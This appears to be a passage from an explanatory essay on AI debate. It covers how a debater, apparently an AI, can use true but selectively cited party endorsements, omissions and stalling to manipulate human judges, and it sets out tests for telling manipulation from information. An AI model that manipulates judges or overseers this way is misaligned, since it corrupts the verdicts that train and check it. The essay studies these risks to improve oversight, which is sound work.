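### When the issue matters to the judge

Somebody who cares about an issue has probably learned more about it, so an endorsement should tell them less. But people may also feel a stronger need to stand with their party on the issues they care about most. For *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 Americans several weeks before the 2018 midterm elections how much they cared about each of twenty issues. Just after the elections, they asked the same people for their positions. In some questions they said that President Trump had taken a liberal position, in some that he had taken a conservative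 one, and in some they did not mention him.

Barber and Pope scored support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table shows how far Trump's position moved the Republicans who cared least about an issue and those who cared most.

| Trump's position | Republicans who cared "not at all" | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.32 | +0.22 |
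| Conservative | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Caring about an issue made Republicans resist Trump when he took a liberal position, and follow him more when he took a conservative one. Neither inference from better knowledge nor loyalty to the leader predicts both changes. Both are consistent with people more readily accepting messages that agree with what they already think. That could be motivated reasoning in defence of their own views instead of the party's. It could also be reasonable, if a committed conservative has good grounds to think Trump is more likely to be right when he takes a conservative position.

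Even Republicans who cared very much moved a fair distance towards liberal positions, so caring about an issue gives only partial protection. The estimates for those who cared least are imprecise because people rarely said they did not care at all.

About 70% of the variation in importance ratings was between issues for the same person, and the rest was between people. When Barber and Pope replaced each person's ratings with the public's average concern about an issue, the effect disappeared. To predict how an endorsement will affect Mara, an experimenter therefore needs to know how much she herself cares about water prices.

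### Mixed motives and different judges

*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* tests a stronger version of motivated reasoning, in which a party's position stops people from taking in opposing arguments. In this survey experiment, partisans read persuasive messages on 24 policy issues, and some also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed. The leaders' positions often changed people's views more than the messages did, but people responded to the messages just as much when they knew their leader disagreed.

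This is evidence against displacement, and it covers many more issues than the California tax experiment. But it does not rule out loyalty. If Ivo's *m* stays at 2 whatever anyone argues, a good argument from Bob still changes Ivo's odds by the same proportion as it would without the endorsement, so Ivo takes in every argument and still ends up too favourable to Harbour.

Comparisons between people give no clearer answer. If partisans reason mainly to defend their party, the more analytic ones should be better at it and so more biased. But *Bayesian or biased?* found that more analytic people ended up with political beliefs closer to those an unbiased Bayesian would hold. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka, in *Understanding Partisan Cue Receptivity*, conclude that people who follow party cues are more often using their mental abilities to express an identity than making up for limited abilities, though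 support for the identity explanation was mixed and varied between their studies. The two papers' findings are compatible if analytic people revise their beliefs well but also like to take their party's side on policy.

A mixture of inference and loyalty fits the evidence better than either alone. Loyalty cannot explain why the lobbying story and the consultation with experts changed how far people followed their party, and inference has trouble explaining why some people moved towards their party because they expected to defend their affiliation to it. Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, argue that motivated reasoning theory can reconcile the rival approaches to party influence because it allows for both accuracy and directional goals.

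The averages do not show whether each person combines inference with loyalty or whether some people rely on one and some on the other. Each person in Robison's experiments saw only one version of the article, so the lobbying story could have halved the party's influence on everybody, or removed it for half of them and left it unchanged for the rest. An exploratory analysis suggests that people did differ. The story made Republicans less optimistic about the policy's results but did not have this effect on Democrats, although both groups followed their party less.

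An endorsement can therefore inform Mara and bias Ivo even though it moves both to 67%. How far she moves depends on how often Harbour has backed bills she would favour, so a worse record would have moved her less. If Bob showed that Harbour had changed its position after a donation from the pipe-repair company, she would move back towards 50%. Ivo would have gone to 67% even if Harbour had chosen its position by tossing a coin, and Bob's evidence would leave him there.

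## When a true endorsement informs and when it exploits

Suppose the arguments about the water bill have left a judge at 30%, and Harbour's record justifies a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The party's endorsement should raise the judge to 39%, so Bob should still win. But Alice may have learned from past debates that Harbour voters react to such announcements as if the ratio were 4, in which case it can expect this judge to go to 63% and side with the bill. Alice would then win without saying anything false, because the judge gives a true sentence too much weight.

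*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells you about recent plane crashes because they don't want you to board a plane. The crashes happened, but mentioning them suggests that your flight is more dangerous than it is. The same remark would be useful if your plane had the fault that caused the crashes. So a true statement can either inform or exploit, and philosophers who study manipulation disagree about what makes the difference.

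### What counts as manipulation

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) surveys attempts to define manipulation more precisely.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. Alice's sentence doesn't bypass Mara's reason, because Mara reads it, considers it and could ignore it. But guilt trips and peer pressure don't completely bypass reason either, and most people call them manipulative. If the account is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, it wrongly includes things like graphic warnings about smoking.

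Massimo Renzo and Moti Gorin also define manipulation in terms of reason, but they don't require that it bypass reason. For Gorin, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Renzo, manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons against them, getting them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits Ivo, who deliberates but sides with Alice because he would hate Harbour to be wrong. If Alice wrote the sentence to produce that reaction, she manipulated him on Renzo's account, even if the bill is good. Mara's case is harder, because the account has to specify which reasons matter. Harbour's support is a reason for her given what she knows, but it may not be one given how Harbour reached its position.

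In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation is an attempt to make somebody fall short of the standards that mental states should meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this type of account the most influential but rejects it.

On Noggle's account, the judge whom Alice pushes to 63% ends up with a faulty belief, but Mara doesn't if she moves from 50% to 67% and the true likelihood ratio is 2. The standard for attention covers a problem that probabilities don't measure. If Alice repeats the endorsement in every turn, Mara may spend her twenty minutes thinking about Harbour instead of what a family of six would pay, without believing anything false about either.

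In Noggle's early account, a mental state is faulty if the *influencer* thinks it is, whereas other philosophers ask whether it really is faulty. If Alice sincerely overrates Harbour's record and passes that confidence on to Mara, this could be manipulation only on the second view. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgment. Ivo might conclude that the bill would hurt poor households and still side with Alice because he can't bring himself to oppose Harbour. He would have no false belief, but he would have made the mistake of acting against his better judgment.

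Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Mara can see the endorsement and knows that Alice wants to win. But she may not realize how strongly the party's name affects her. Cohen's students, for example, rated their party's influence low even when it had reversed their preferences. Mara may also not know that Alice chose the sentence because of how Harbour voters react to it.

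Checking only whether a debater's goal is hidden is a poor test for manipulation in a debate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user. On that definition, a debater could hardly ever manipulate a judge about the debated question, because the judge knows from the rules which answer each debater is defending. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. Manipulation can also work when it is noticed, as when someone recognises a guilt trip and still gives in to it.

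Carroll and colleagues don't choose one definition. They describe four features that a definition for AI systems might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to do something if that would increase its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and look for paths from the system's actions to its reward. In debate, every such path runs through the judge's beliefs, so even an honest debater has an incentive to change them. The worrying incentive is narrower, and exists if Alice can gain votes along a path that runs through the judge's loyalty and would exist whatever the bill contained.

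Carroll and colleagues say a system *intends* a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require a human-like mind. One sign of intent is that the system changes what it does when the effects change. If Alice cites Harbour's support only when the judge is a Harbour voter, it is probably doing so for the effect on the judge. But an honest debater might do the same, because a Harbour voter can learn more than other voters from Harbour's support about what she would want.

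Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to those people. His account therefore doesn't require showing that Alice means to mislead anyone. It fits a debater trained only on verdicts rather well, because nothing in that training distinguishes winning a vote by informing the judge from winning it by exploiting loyalty.

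*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. According to Carroll and colleagues, people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded. *Harm* means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so identifying it requires a view about what would otherwise have happened. In a political debate, the obvious harm to a judge is a verdict further from the one she would reach with full information.

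### The case that cues are reasons

A *nudge* influences people's choices without removing any of their options. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Neil Levy (2017) defends *nudges to reason*, which change minds by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. He disagrees with several of these accounts, which assume that anyone who chooses a source for its effect on the audience is bypassing the audience's reason.

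Levy's main example resembles Alice's tactic. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested corrections of myths about President Obama's policies. When a liberal news channel reported a correction from a liberal think tank, conservatives' attitudes towards Obama became more negative. When the channel and the think tank were both conservative, the correction worked. Adam Berinsky found that Republican sources could correct myths about Obama's health care law for both liberals and conservatives. Levy recommends choosing sources accordingly.

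Levy argues that weighing testimony by its source is part of reasoning. People can't check most of what they need to know, so they look for signs that a speaker is accurate and means them well. Someone who shares their outlook is less likely to want to exploit them, and someone who speaks against their own interests has probably seen strong evidence. A critic could object that evidence has the same weight whoever reports it, so choosing a conservative source for conservatives exploits a weakness. On Levy's view, though, when Alice picks Harbour's endorsement for a Harbour voter, it picks a reason the voter can assess.

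In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy extends the argument to nudges in general, which he thinks often work as implicit recommendations. In one study he discusses, lung specialists read about a patient. Of those who had to decide whether to order a scan, 54% ordered it. Of those told that a doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias, since they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy answers that a qualified colleague's decision is also evidence about what the patient needs.

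Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that letting partisanship affect whose testimony you accept is not always an epistemic vice, or bad habit of forming beliefs. The argument fits Mara's position if she trusts Harbour more than Orchard on whether the bill is fair to poor households, which depends partly on values, but not on how quickly the reservoir will fall.

Levy's argument has limits that matter for debate. A nudge to reason has to make people more responsive to genuine evidence. In his examples somebody already knows that the correction is true, whereas in a debate Alice may be defending the wrong answer. Levy also accepts that a nudge can undermine autonomy by presenting bad reasons, just as a bad argument can. He has shown that appealing to a trusted source can give people reasons, but not that this particular source gives Mara a good one.

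Geoff Keeling objects in *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics* that Levy fails to show that nudges to reason respect autonomy. Levy replies in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling shows at most that these nudges may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways and circumstances. That reply may be enough to defend a public health campaign, but it is less reassuring about debate, where training could lead debaters to find those uses.

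A different reply, Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2023), accepts most of what Levy says. It agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, because many shortcuts are good rules and people can set them aside when they see a better way to reason. But it argues that the designer of a nudge can use that good reasoning to lead people to the designer's own ends. Suppose Mara follows the sensible rule that Harbour usually protects poor households, and Alice knows that this bill is an exception. Mara makes no error in reasoning, and Alice relies on that to mislead her, so it is not enough to check whether the judge reasoned well.

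### Four tests and how to break them

The accounts of manipulation and Levy's defence suggest four tests for whether an endorsement informs or exploits a judge.

1. **Weight:** does the judge move about as far as the evidence warrants?
2. **Acceptance:** would the judge accept the influence after learning why the debater cited the endorsement?
3. **Verdict:** does the endorsement bring the verdict nearer to the judge's full-information judgment?
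4. **Debater:** would the debater cite the endorsement whichever side were right?

The weight test comes from Noggle's concern with faulty beliefs. It flags the judge who goes to 63% instead of 39%, but not Ivo, who moves to 67% out of loyalty and happens to match the evidence. To detect his loyalty, an experimenter would have to ask how far he would have moved if Harbour's record had been worse. The test's result also depends on whose evidence is used. If Alice knows that the bill is an exception to Harbour's usual policy, Mara's move is correct given what Mara knows but too large given what Alice knows. A stricter version would compare Mara's move with the one she should make if she also had the debater's information about the endorsement.

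The acceptance test comes from the worry about hidden influence. A useful explanation of the endorsement would be "Alice cited it because Harbour voters give endorsements more weight than the party's record justifies." "Alice cited it to win" is too general, because it is true of everything Alice writes. If Mara would give the endorsement less weight after hearing the useful explanation, Alice was probably benefiting from a mistake.

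Levy points out that such tests often give the wrong answer because people have false theories about how they reason. Many think, for instance, that emotion only distorts judgment, although it also helps them notice which options deserve attention. Mara might reject a sound inference because following a party sounds unintelligent. Ivo might make the opposite mistake and approve of his own bias.

The timing of the question also matters. A judge who has just sided with Alice may approve of the influence because it worked. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want to be influenced, and perhaps asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Mara could state before the debate how much she wants party positions to count, and an experimenter could compare her answer with her verdict.

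The verdict test, which looks at harm, is unreliable for a single debate because good evidence sometimes misleads. If Harbour backs 40% of poor bills, its endorsement will sometimes lead a careful judge to support one, but this doesn't make the endorsement exploitative. The test works better over many debates. If half of all bills are good and Harbour backs 80% of those, a judge who always follows Harbour will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

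But Ivo's blind loyalty would also raise his accuracy from 50% to 70%, so the test would count the endorsements as helpful to him. If Ivo could have been right 80% of the time by reading the arguments, the same loyalty would lower his accuracy by ten points. The result therefore depends on what the judge would have done without the endorsement. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with recommendation systems, where researchers have to decide what people would have seen without the system.

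The debater test comes from Gorin's idea that manipulators don't track reasons. Claudia Mills similarly writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". If Alice would cite Harbour whether the bill was good or poor, that counts against Alice under the test. But on a literal reading, any debater who defends an assigned answer with whatever true evidence supports it fails the test.

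It also misses that a debater who is indifferent to the truth can pass on useful information. Suppose Alice cites Harbour's support whenever Harbour has given it, and can never fake it. The sentence then appears exactly when Harbour backs a bill, so Alice's indifference doesn't weaken the evidence.

A better version is to check whether Alice would still cite the endorsement after learning that it had nothing to do with the bill's merits. An experimenter could give Alice a document showing that Harbour chose its position by tossing a coin. A debater who wants to inform the judge would drop the endorsement or disclose the coin toss. If Alice still writes "The Harbour Party backs this bill" and doesn't mention the coin toss, it is trying to influence the judge in a way that doesn't depend on the endorsement's value as evidence.

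This version measures what the debater is disposed to do, while the weight test measures what happens to the judge, so the two can give different results. Alice may hope to exploit Mara but inform her instead, because Mara gives the endorsement the weight it deserves. An honest debater may also trigger Ivo's loyalty by accident. A developer would have reason to worry about both cases, because Alice could succeed in exploiting the next judge, and Ivo's vote would reward the honest debater for something other than a good argument.

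### Hard cases

Suppose Mara has only ten minutes, half as much time as before, and lacks the expertise to follow the forecasts. The endorsement passes the weight test if she moves to 67%, and it will improve her verdicts over many bills if her only alternative is guessing. She would probably also accept the influence, since she knows she needs a shortcut. Levy argues that tired or overloaded people are temporarily less expert and should therefore rely more on testimony. So even heavy reliance on Harbour can be reasonable in this case.

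The answer changes if Alice caused the overload. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among manipulative tactics making people doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. Alice could explain a simple price schedule in needlessly technical terms and then offer Harbour's position as an easier way to decide. Mara would still be right to use the endorsement, given her confusion. But Alice would have created the ignorance that makes it valuable, and it would be fair to compare Mara's verdict with the one she could have reached after a clear explanation.

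Suppose the water bill is good and Ivo supports it only because Harbour does. He passes the verdict test, but on Renzo's account something is still wrong, because Ivo has done the right thing for the wrong reason. If only this bill mattered, it would be hard to say what he had lost. But his vote also trains the debaters, so the endorsement's effect on him is a problem even when it helps him.

**A judge who values party solidarity for itself.** Ivo might say he isn't making a mistake. He thinks people should stand by their party even when it gets some policies wrong, and he would say so openly. Let *b* be the bill's value to him apart from the party's position, and *s* the value he places on siding with Harbour. He supports the bill whenever *b* + *s* is above zero. If *b* is −2 and *s* is 3, he supports a bill he admits would do some harm.

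By this judge's standards, the endorsement is part of what makes the bill deserve support, as well as evidence that it does. A likelihood ratio based only on the bill's effects would leave this out, and he would easily pass the acceptance and verdict tests. Someone could check whether he means it by telling him what the bill would cost poor households and asking whether he still thinks solidarity is worth it.

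Even a sincere answer might not settle how he should judge the debate. His wish to stand with Harbour is relevant to how he should vote as a party member, but however strong it is, it has no bearing on whether the bill would serve the public. Developers who ask only whether the legislature "should" pass the bill leave judges to choose between these questions. Carroll and colleagues also caution that it may be unethical to respect some of people's preferences about how a system influences them. A judge's wish to have a debate confirm the party's position could be one.

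If Alice and Bob are debating whether most Harbour voters want the water bill, Harbour's position on the bill is evidence about the question being debated. Suppose the party backs 90% of the bills that most of its voters want and 30% of the rest. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which should move a judge from 50% to 75%. An Orchard voter should move as far as Mara, because neither has to share Harbour's values to learn what its supporters think.

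The endorsement can still mislead here. Parties sometimes back policies for their donors, and loyal judges may want to believe that the party speaks for its voters. Voters also follow parties, so if Harbour announced its support last week, the announcement may have made the bill more popular. The endorsement would then be better evidence about a poll next month than about one taken before the announcement. If the question is what Harbour voters would want with full information, Mara can learn very little from support that depends only on the announcement.

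An endorsement can mislead when the debater leaves out the reason for it. Suppose Alice knows that Harbour backs the bill only as a favour to the pipe-repair company, and doesn't mention it. Mara's confidence rises to 67%, but it would have stayed at 50% if she had known what Alice knows. She would also withdraw her acceptance once she learned the reason. Alice fails the revised debater test because it cites support that it knows is worthless as evidence.

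This is the clearest case of exploitation, even if the bill turns out to be good. It closely resembles the plane crashes, because the true sentence suggests something false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which one intends to cause a belief that one thinks is false. If Alice did not know about the favour, it did not deceive Mara in this sense. Klenk could still call Alice negligent if it had the committee's records and never considered whether Harbour's reasons were good.

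Across these cases, the weight test is the best guide to whether an endorsement informs a judge, provided the test accounts for what the debater knows and how the judge would react to a worse record. The revised debater test is the best guide to whether a debater is trying to exploit the judge. Acceptance and improved verdicts are useful supporting evidence, but an endorsement can produce both by accident.

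### Objections to the full-information standard

The verdict test assumes a judge's values are independent of the party, because the full-information judgment holds those values fixed. But Mara may care about water bills for poor households partly because she has spent twenty years listening to Harbour politicians. In that case, Harbour has already partly shaped the standard used to check its influence.

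One reply is that every value comes from somewhere, and learning a value from a party is no worse than learning it from a parent. A judge could disown any values she would give up if she understood how she acquired them. Levy thinks that asking people whether they would endorse an influence often separates indoctrination from ordinary influence, even though it fails elsewhere. But Mara would have to answer with her current values, which may have come from Harbour.

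Imagining Mara without the party doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues discuss proposals to compare people's preferences with the "natural shifts" they would have undergone without an AI system, and point out that those shifts might have made people more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised. If Mara had never heard of Harbour, she might have joined Orchard, and her values would be no more authentic. If both versions of her would support the bill with full information, the origin of her values doesn't affect the verdict. If they would disagree, somebody has to choose which values count, because more facts about water can't settle that.

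A second objection is that the standard adds facts without removing biases. Even if Ivo knew everything about the bill, he might still side with Harbour because he can't bear to see it lose. That would be his full-information judgment, so the standard would count it as correct despite the bias. To avoid this, the standard has to treat loyalty he would disown as an error and loyalty he would defend as one of his values. The verdict test then depends on the acceptance test and shares its weaknesses.

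An experimenter could look for this problem by giving two groups of similar judges the same thorough briefing and telling only one group where the parties stand. After the briefing, judges who use the endorsement only as evidence about the bill's contents should have little use for it. If the two groups still reach different verdicts, the judges who know the parties' positions may value solidarity, expect Harbour's support to affect how the utility carries out the bill, or be biased, but the comparison would not show which explanation is right.

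Somebody also has to choose what goes in the briefing. Harbour and Orchard may disagree about whether the repair company's profits or the history of earlier water reforms are relevant, and that choice could decide the result. Carroll and colleagues expect any attempt to define which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are harmful to be politically fraught. Asking both parties to approve the briefing would help, but they might agree to omit something that embarrasses them both.

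Even a good briefing shows only what similar judges conclude, and they may not agree. Suppose 60% of informed Harbour voters support the water bill, but only 50% of uninformed voters do. Alice's sentence then raises support among the uninformed to 75%. Their support was 10 points too low and is now 15 points too high, so the endorsement has moved them further from the informed result. If it had raised support to exactly 60%, the group's total would have been right, but the people it persuaded might have been those who would oppose the bill if they knew more. An experimenter could not tell whether Mara was one of them, because nobody can observe what she would decide if she were informed.

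## Selective citation and what the opposing debater can correct

*Selective citation* means reporting only the true endorsements that favour one's own side. Economists study this as *strategic disclosure*, in which an informed speaker cannot lie but may stay silent, and the listener has to interpret both the statement and the silence. The prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* encouraged selective citation by telling debaters to prioritise sources that strongly supported their own stance. The paper's judging criteria penalised debaters for making unsupported claims or misrepresenting evidence, but a debater can cite selectively without doing either.

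### One endorsement out of five

Suppose Mara trusts five bodies equally: the Harbour Party, a tenants' union, an environmental group, an engineers' association and a council of mayors. Each endorses 60% of good bills and 40% of poor ones, and they decide independently. Mara initially thinks the water bill has a 50% chance of being good. Only the Harbour Party endorses it, and Alice cites that endorsement. How much Mara should change her estimate depends on what she takes the citation to mean.

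| What Mara learns | Probability if the bill is good | Probability if it is poor | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour endorsed the bill | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| At least one of the five endorsed it | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.990 | 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922 | 1.07 | 52% |
| Harbour endorsed it and the other four refused | 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.015 | 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.052 | 0.30 | 23% |

A judge who ignores selection goes to 60%. The second row describes a judge who knows that Alice may name only one body, will name one whenever it can, and has no favourite among them. This judge learns very little, because almost every bill has at least one endorser among the five. The third row describes a judge who knows or can infer that the other four bodies refused.

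The judge at 52% has reasoned correctly from what she knows, but she still sides with Alice, and the full record would have made her side with Bob. She avoids overconfidence because she knows that Alice selects its evidence, but she still doesn't know what the other bodies decided.

The 52% also assumes that Alice has no preference about which endorsement to cite. If she always cites Harbour to a Harbour voter when she can, the citation appears exactly when Harbour has endorsed the bill, and 60% is the right response to it. If she cites the council of mayors instead, Mara can infer that Harbour refused to endorse the bill, and she should fall to 43%.

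### How silence can reveal what a speaker hides

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a sceptical listener can sometimes get the whole truth from a biased speaker. In the paper's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report each one, conceal it or be vague about it, but he cannot misreport it. A buyer then decides how much to purchase.

The same reasoning applies if Alice can prove how many of the five bodies endorsed the bill. If Mara knew the number, her probability that the bill is good would be 12% with no endorsements, 23% with one, 40% with two, 60% with three, 77% with four and 88% with all five.

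1. Suppose Mara ignores silence and stays at 50%. Alice then reports the number if it is three or more, because that raises Mara's confidence.
2. Mara works out that silence means two endorsements or fewer, so silence now lowers her to 32%.
3. With two endorsements, Alice does better by reporting them, since 40% is more than 32%. Silence now means one or none, which lowers Mara to 21%.
4. With one endorsement, Alice does better by reporting that too, since 23% is more than 21%. Silence now means none, and lowers Mara to 12%.

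Economists call this *unravelling*. Alice would like to hide a poor record, but it gains by disclosing the record whenever the news is slightly better than silence would suggest. Milgrom proved that a salesman conceals nothing relevant in any equilibrium where the buyer takes every report seriously and accounts for the salesman's motives. The buyer assumes the worst that the report allows, so the salesman does best by telling him everything.

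The proof requires communication to be free and the buyer to be able to detect withholding. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but Mara usually can't. Suppose she thinks Alice is equally likely to have checked all five bodies and named every endorser, or to have checked only one body, chosen at random. Hearing one name then leaves her at 51% rather than 23%, because the missing names may only mean that Alice didn't look.

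Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of items. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his best items and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. That assumption is useful when evidence comes in degrees. If each body scored the bill out of 100 and Alice reported only her best score, 55, Mara would know that the other four scores were 55 or lower. But an endorsement is either given or not, so assuming that the other four bodies' positions are no better than an endorsement rules out nothing. This is why the judge who knows that Alice may name only one body stays so close to 50%.

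A debate judge also has fewer choices than Milgrom's buyer, who can always buy a little more when the news is a little better. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that when listeners choose from a limited set of actions, full revelation may not be the only relevant outcome, even if the speaker can prove any true fact. If Mara only names a winner, Alice gains nothing by raising Mara's confidence from 21% to 23%. And if "at least one body backs this bill" raises it to 52%, Alice can win with that sentence whether one body endorsed the bill or all five did. Rewarding debaters by their share of votes from several judges might reduce this problem, because small changes in confidence could then win extra votes.

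Unravelling also requires listeners to be suspicious when information is left out. In a laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* increased the number of attributes senders could disclose from one to two. Senders revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to distrust omissions, but receivers did not become more sceptical. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a model closer to Alice's position, in which a sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and confirmed the model's main qualitative predictions. Still, the first experiment gives a reason not to count on Mara inferring the four refusals by herself.

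### What an opponent adds

Suppose Mara believes every true statement she hears and never wonders what is missing. Alice's citation brings her confidence in Alice's side to 60%. Bob knows that the full record would bring it to 23%, so it reports the other four refusals and wins. If the full record had favoured Alice, she would have had the same reason to report it. Whenever leaving out part of the record would change the verdict, the debater who would lose because of the omission has a reason to report the missing part.

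In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined when this kind of competition brings out the truth. A decision maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the parties' interests may not need competition. For someone who is neither, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for the lack of knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two advisers who both wanted the bill passed would keep quiet about the refusals, whereas debate gives one side a reason to mention them.

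*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proves a similar result for a simplified AI debate in which debaters can only reveal true facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that a debater may have selected it. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts and each debater has *N* turns, honest answers win, because either debater could reveal every relevant fact alone. With even one more relevant fact, the result can be completely wrong in the worst case. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) also finds that competing senders always lead the decision-maker to choose as if fully informed, provided that disclosure costs nothing and the senders can prove the exact truth.

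Such results assume that somebody with a reason to correct the verdict knows the missing facts, can prove them and has room to report them, and that the judge responds to them properly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, note that most earlier work, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assumes that all informed senders have the same information. Two AI debaters with the same documents may come close to meeting that assumption, but the others are harder to meet for endorsements.

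A refusal to endorse can be hard to prove. Harbour's vote is in the committee's records, but there may be no record of why the tenants' union said nothing. It may have rejected the bill or never looked at it. If each body considers only half of all bills, it endorses 30% of good bills and 20% of poor ones. An endorsement still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but each missing endorsement now has a ratio of only 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. One endorsement and four silences then take Mara to 47%. Bob still wins narrowly, but the correction is much weaker.

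The opposing debater needs enough room to report the evidence left out. In Kovařík and Carey's model, when pieces of evidence are independent, the judge's remaining error comes from the evidence that nobody cited. The table applies this to the five bodies, with each citation reporting one body's decision. Alice has only one favourable decision to cite, so it has to fill its remaining turns with irrelevant facts.

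| Citations per debater | Odds that the bill is good | Mara's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 3 | 4/9 | 31% |
| 4 | 8/27 | 23% |

If each debater can cite only one decision, Mara learns almost nothing. Whether a bill is good or poor, there is a 91% chance that at least one body endorsed it and at least one did not, so nearly every debate consists of one endorsement and one refusal. Depending on the three decisions she hasn't heard, the full record could put her probability that the bill is good anywhere from 23% to 77%. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats debate as a mechanism for extracting information from two informed opponents, and limits like this one show why the rules of debate matter. The rules could let Bob report all four refusals in one sentence, or they could require the full record from the start.

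Kartik and colleagues model speakers who receive different evidence and choose at the same time whether to reveal it. They show that if revealing evidence is costly, each speaker reveals less when the other reveals more, and adding a second speaker with opposing interests can leave the decision maker worse off. A speaker with fairly good evidence expects the other's evidence to move the decision maker closer to what the speaker believes is true, so he gains less by revealing his own.

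If speakers instead lose something by concealing evidence, each reveals more when the other does, and the decision maker always benefits from having both. A tight word limit is like a loss from revealing evidence, because a sentence about refusals takes space from a sentence about water prices. If a judge punishes debaters for omissions that their opponents expose, debaters lose something by concealing evidence. The comparison with debate is loose, since Bob can read Alice's citation before deciding how to answer.

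### Answering a sentence that is true

Reporting the refusals works because Mara lacked a fact. If she instead knew about all five bodies but gave Harbour's endorsement a likelihood ratio of 4 when the correct ratio is 1.5, Bob would have no missing fact to supply from the record.

Debate has strong tools against false statements. Under the 2018 proposal, judges automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues point out that, if lies are easier to refute than the truth, this rule means an optimal debater never lies. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol that makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question. If a claim is incorrect, the protocol lets the opponent efficiently find a flawed sub-claim to show the human judge.

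Alice's sentence has no flawed sub-claim. Harbour does back the bill, and its support does make the bill somewhat more likely to be good. Mara's mistake is in how much she lets that support change her view, and Alice never said how much it should.

Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish statements that the opponent shows to be misleading. They also suggested that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, debaters could be required to state their confidence in each piece. If Alice had to write that Harbour's support quadruples the odds that the bill is good, Bob could attack that number. But they expected people to find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and wanted experiments before anyone relied on such debates.

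Without a stated number, Bob has to raise the question of weight and then answer it. "The Harbour Party backs this bill." takes 34 characters. "Harbour wrote this bill, and it has backed nearly every bill it ever wrote, good or bad, so its support tells you very little." takes 126, before Bob gives any evidence for it. That fits in a turn of 750 characters, but a list of earlier bills and what they did to poor households would take up much of the turn. Mara would also be reading about Harbour during that time instead of the price of water.

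Alice can cite a Harbour mayor in its next turn and a Harbour economist in the one after. Kovařík and Carey describe a similar form of stalling, in which a debater raises a point that looks damaging until the opponent explains it away. In the worst version, each point takes the honest debater several turns to answer, and the judge runs out of patience. Bob's best defence is to answer the whole series at once by explaining that these people all follow the party's line and so add little to its endorsement.

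Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that debaters can persuade people without new facts. Their AI debaters argued about who was guilty in detective stories and were told not to invent evidence. Both sides opened with true facts chosen to favour their own case. The experimenters then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or length. Averaged over four such techniques, the rewriting moved the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. But the other side's speeches stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this shift a tailored reply would have undone. The researchers had also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

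### When the judge's party is on the wrong side

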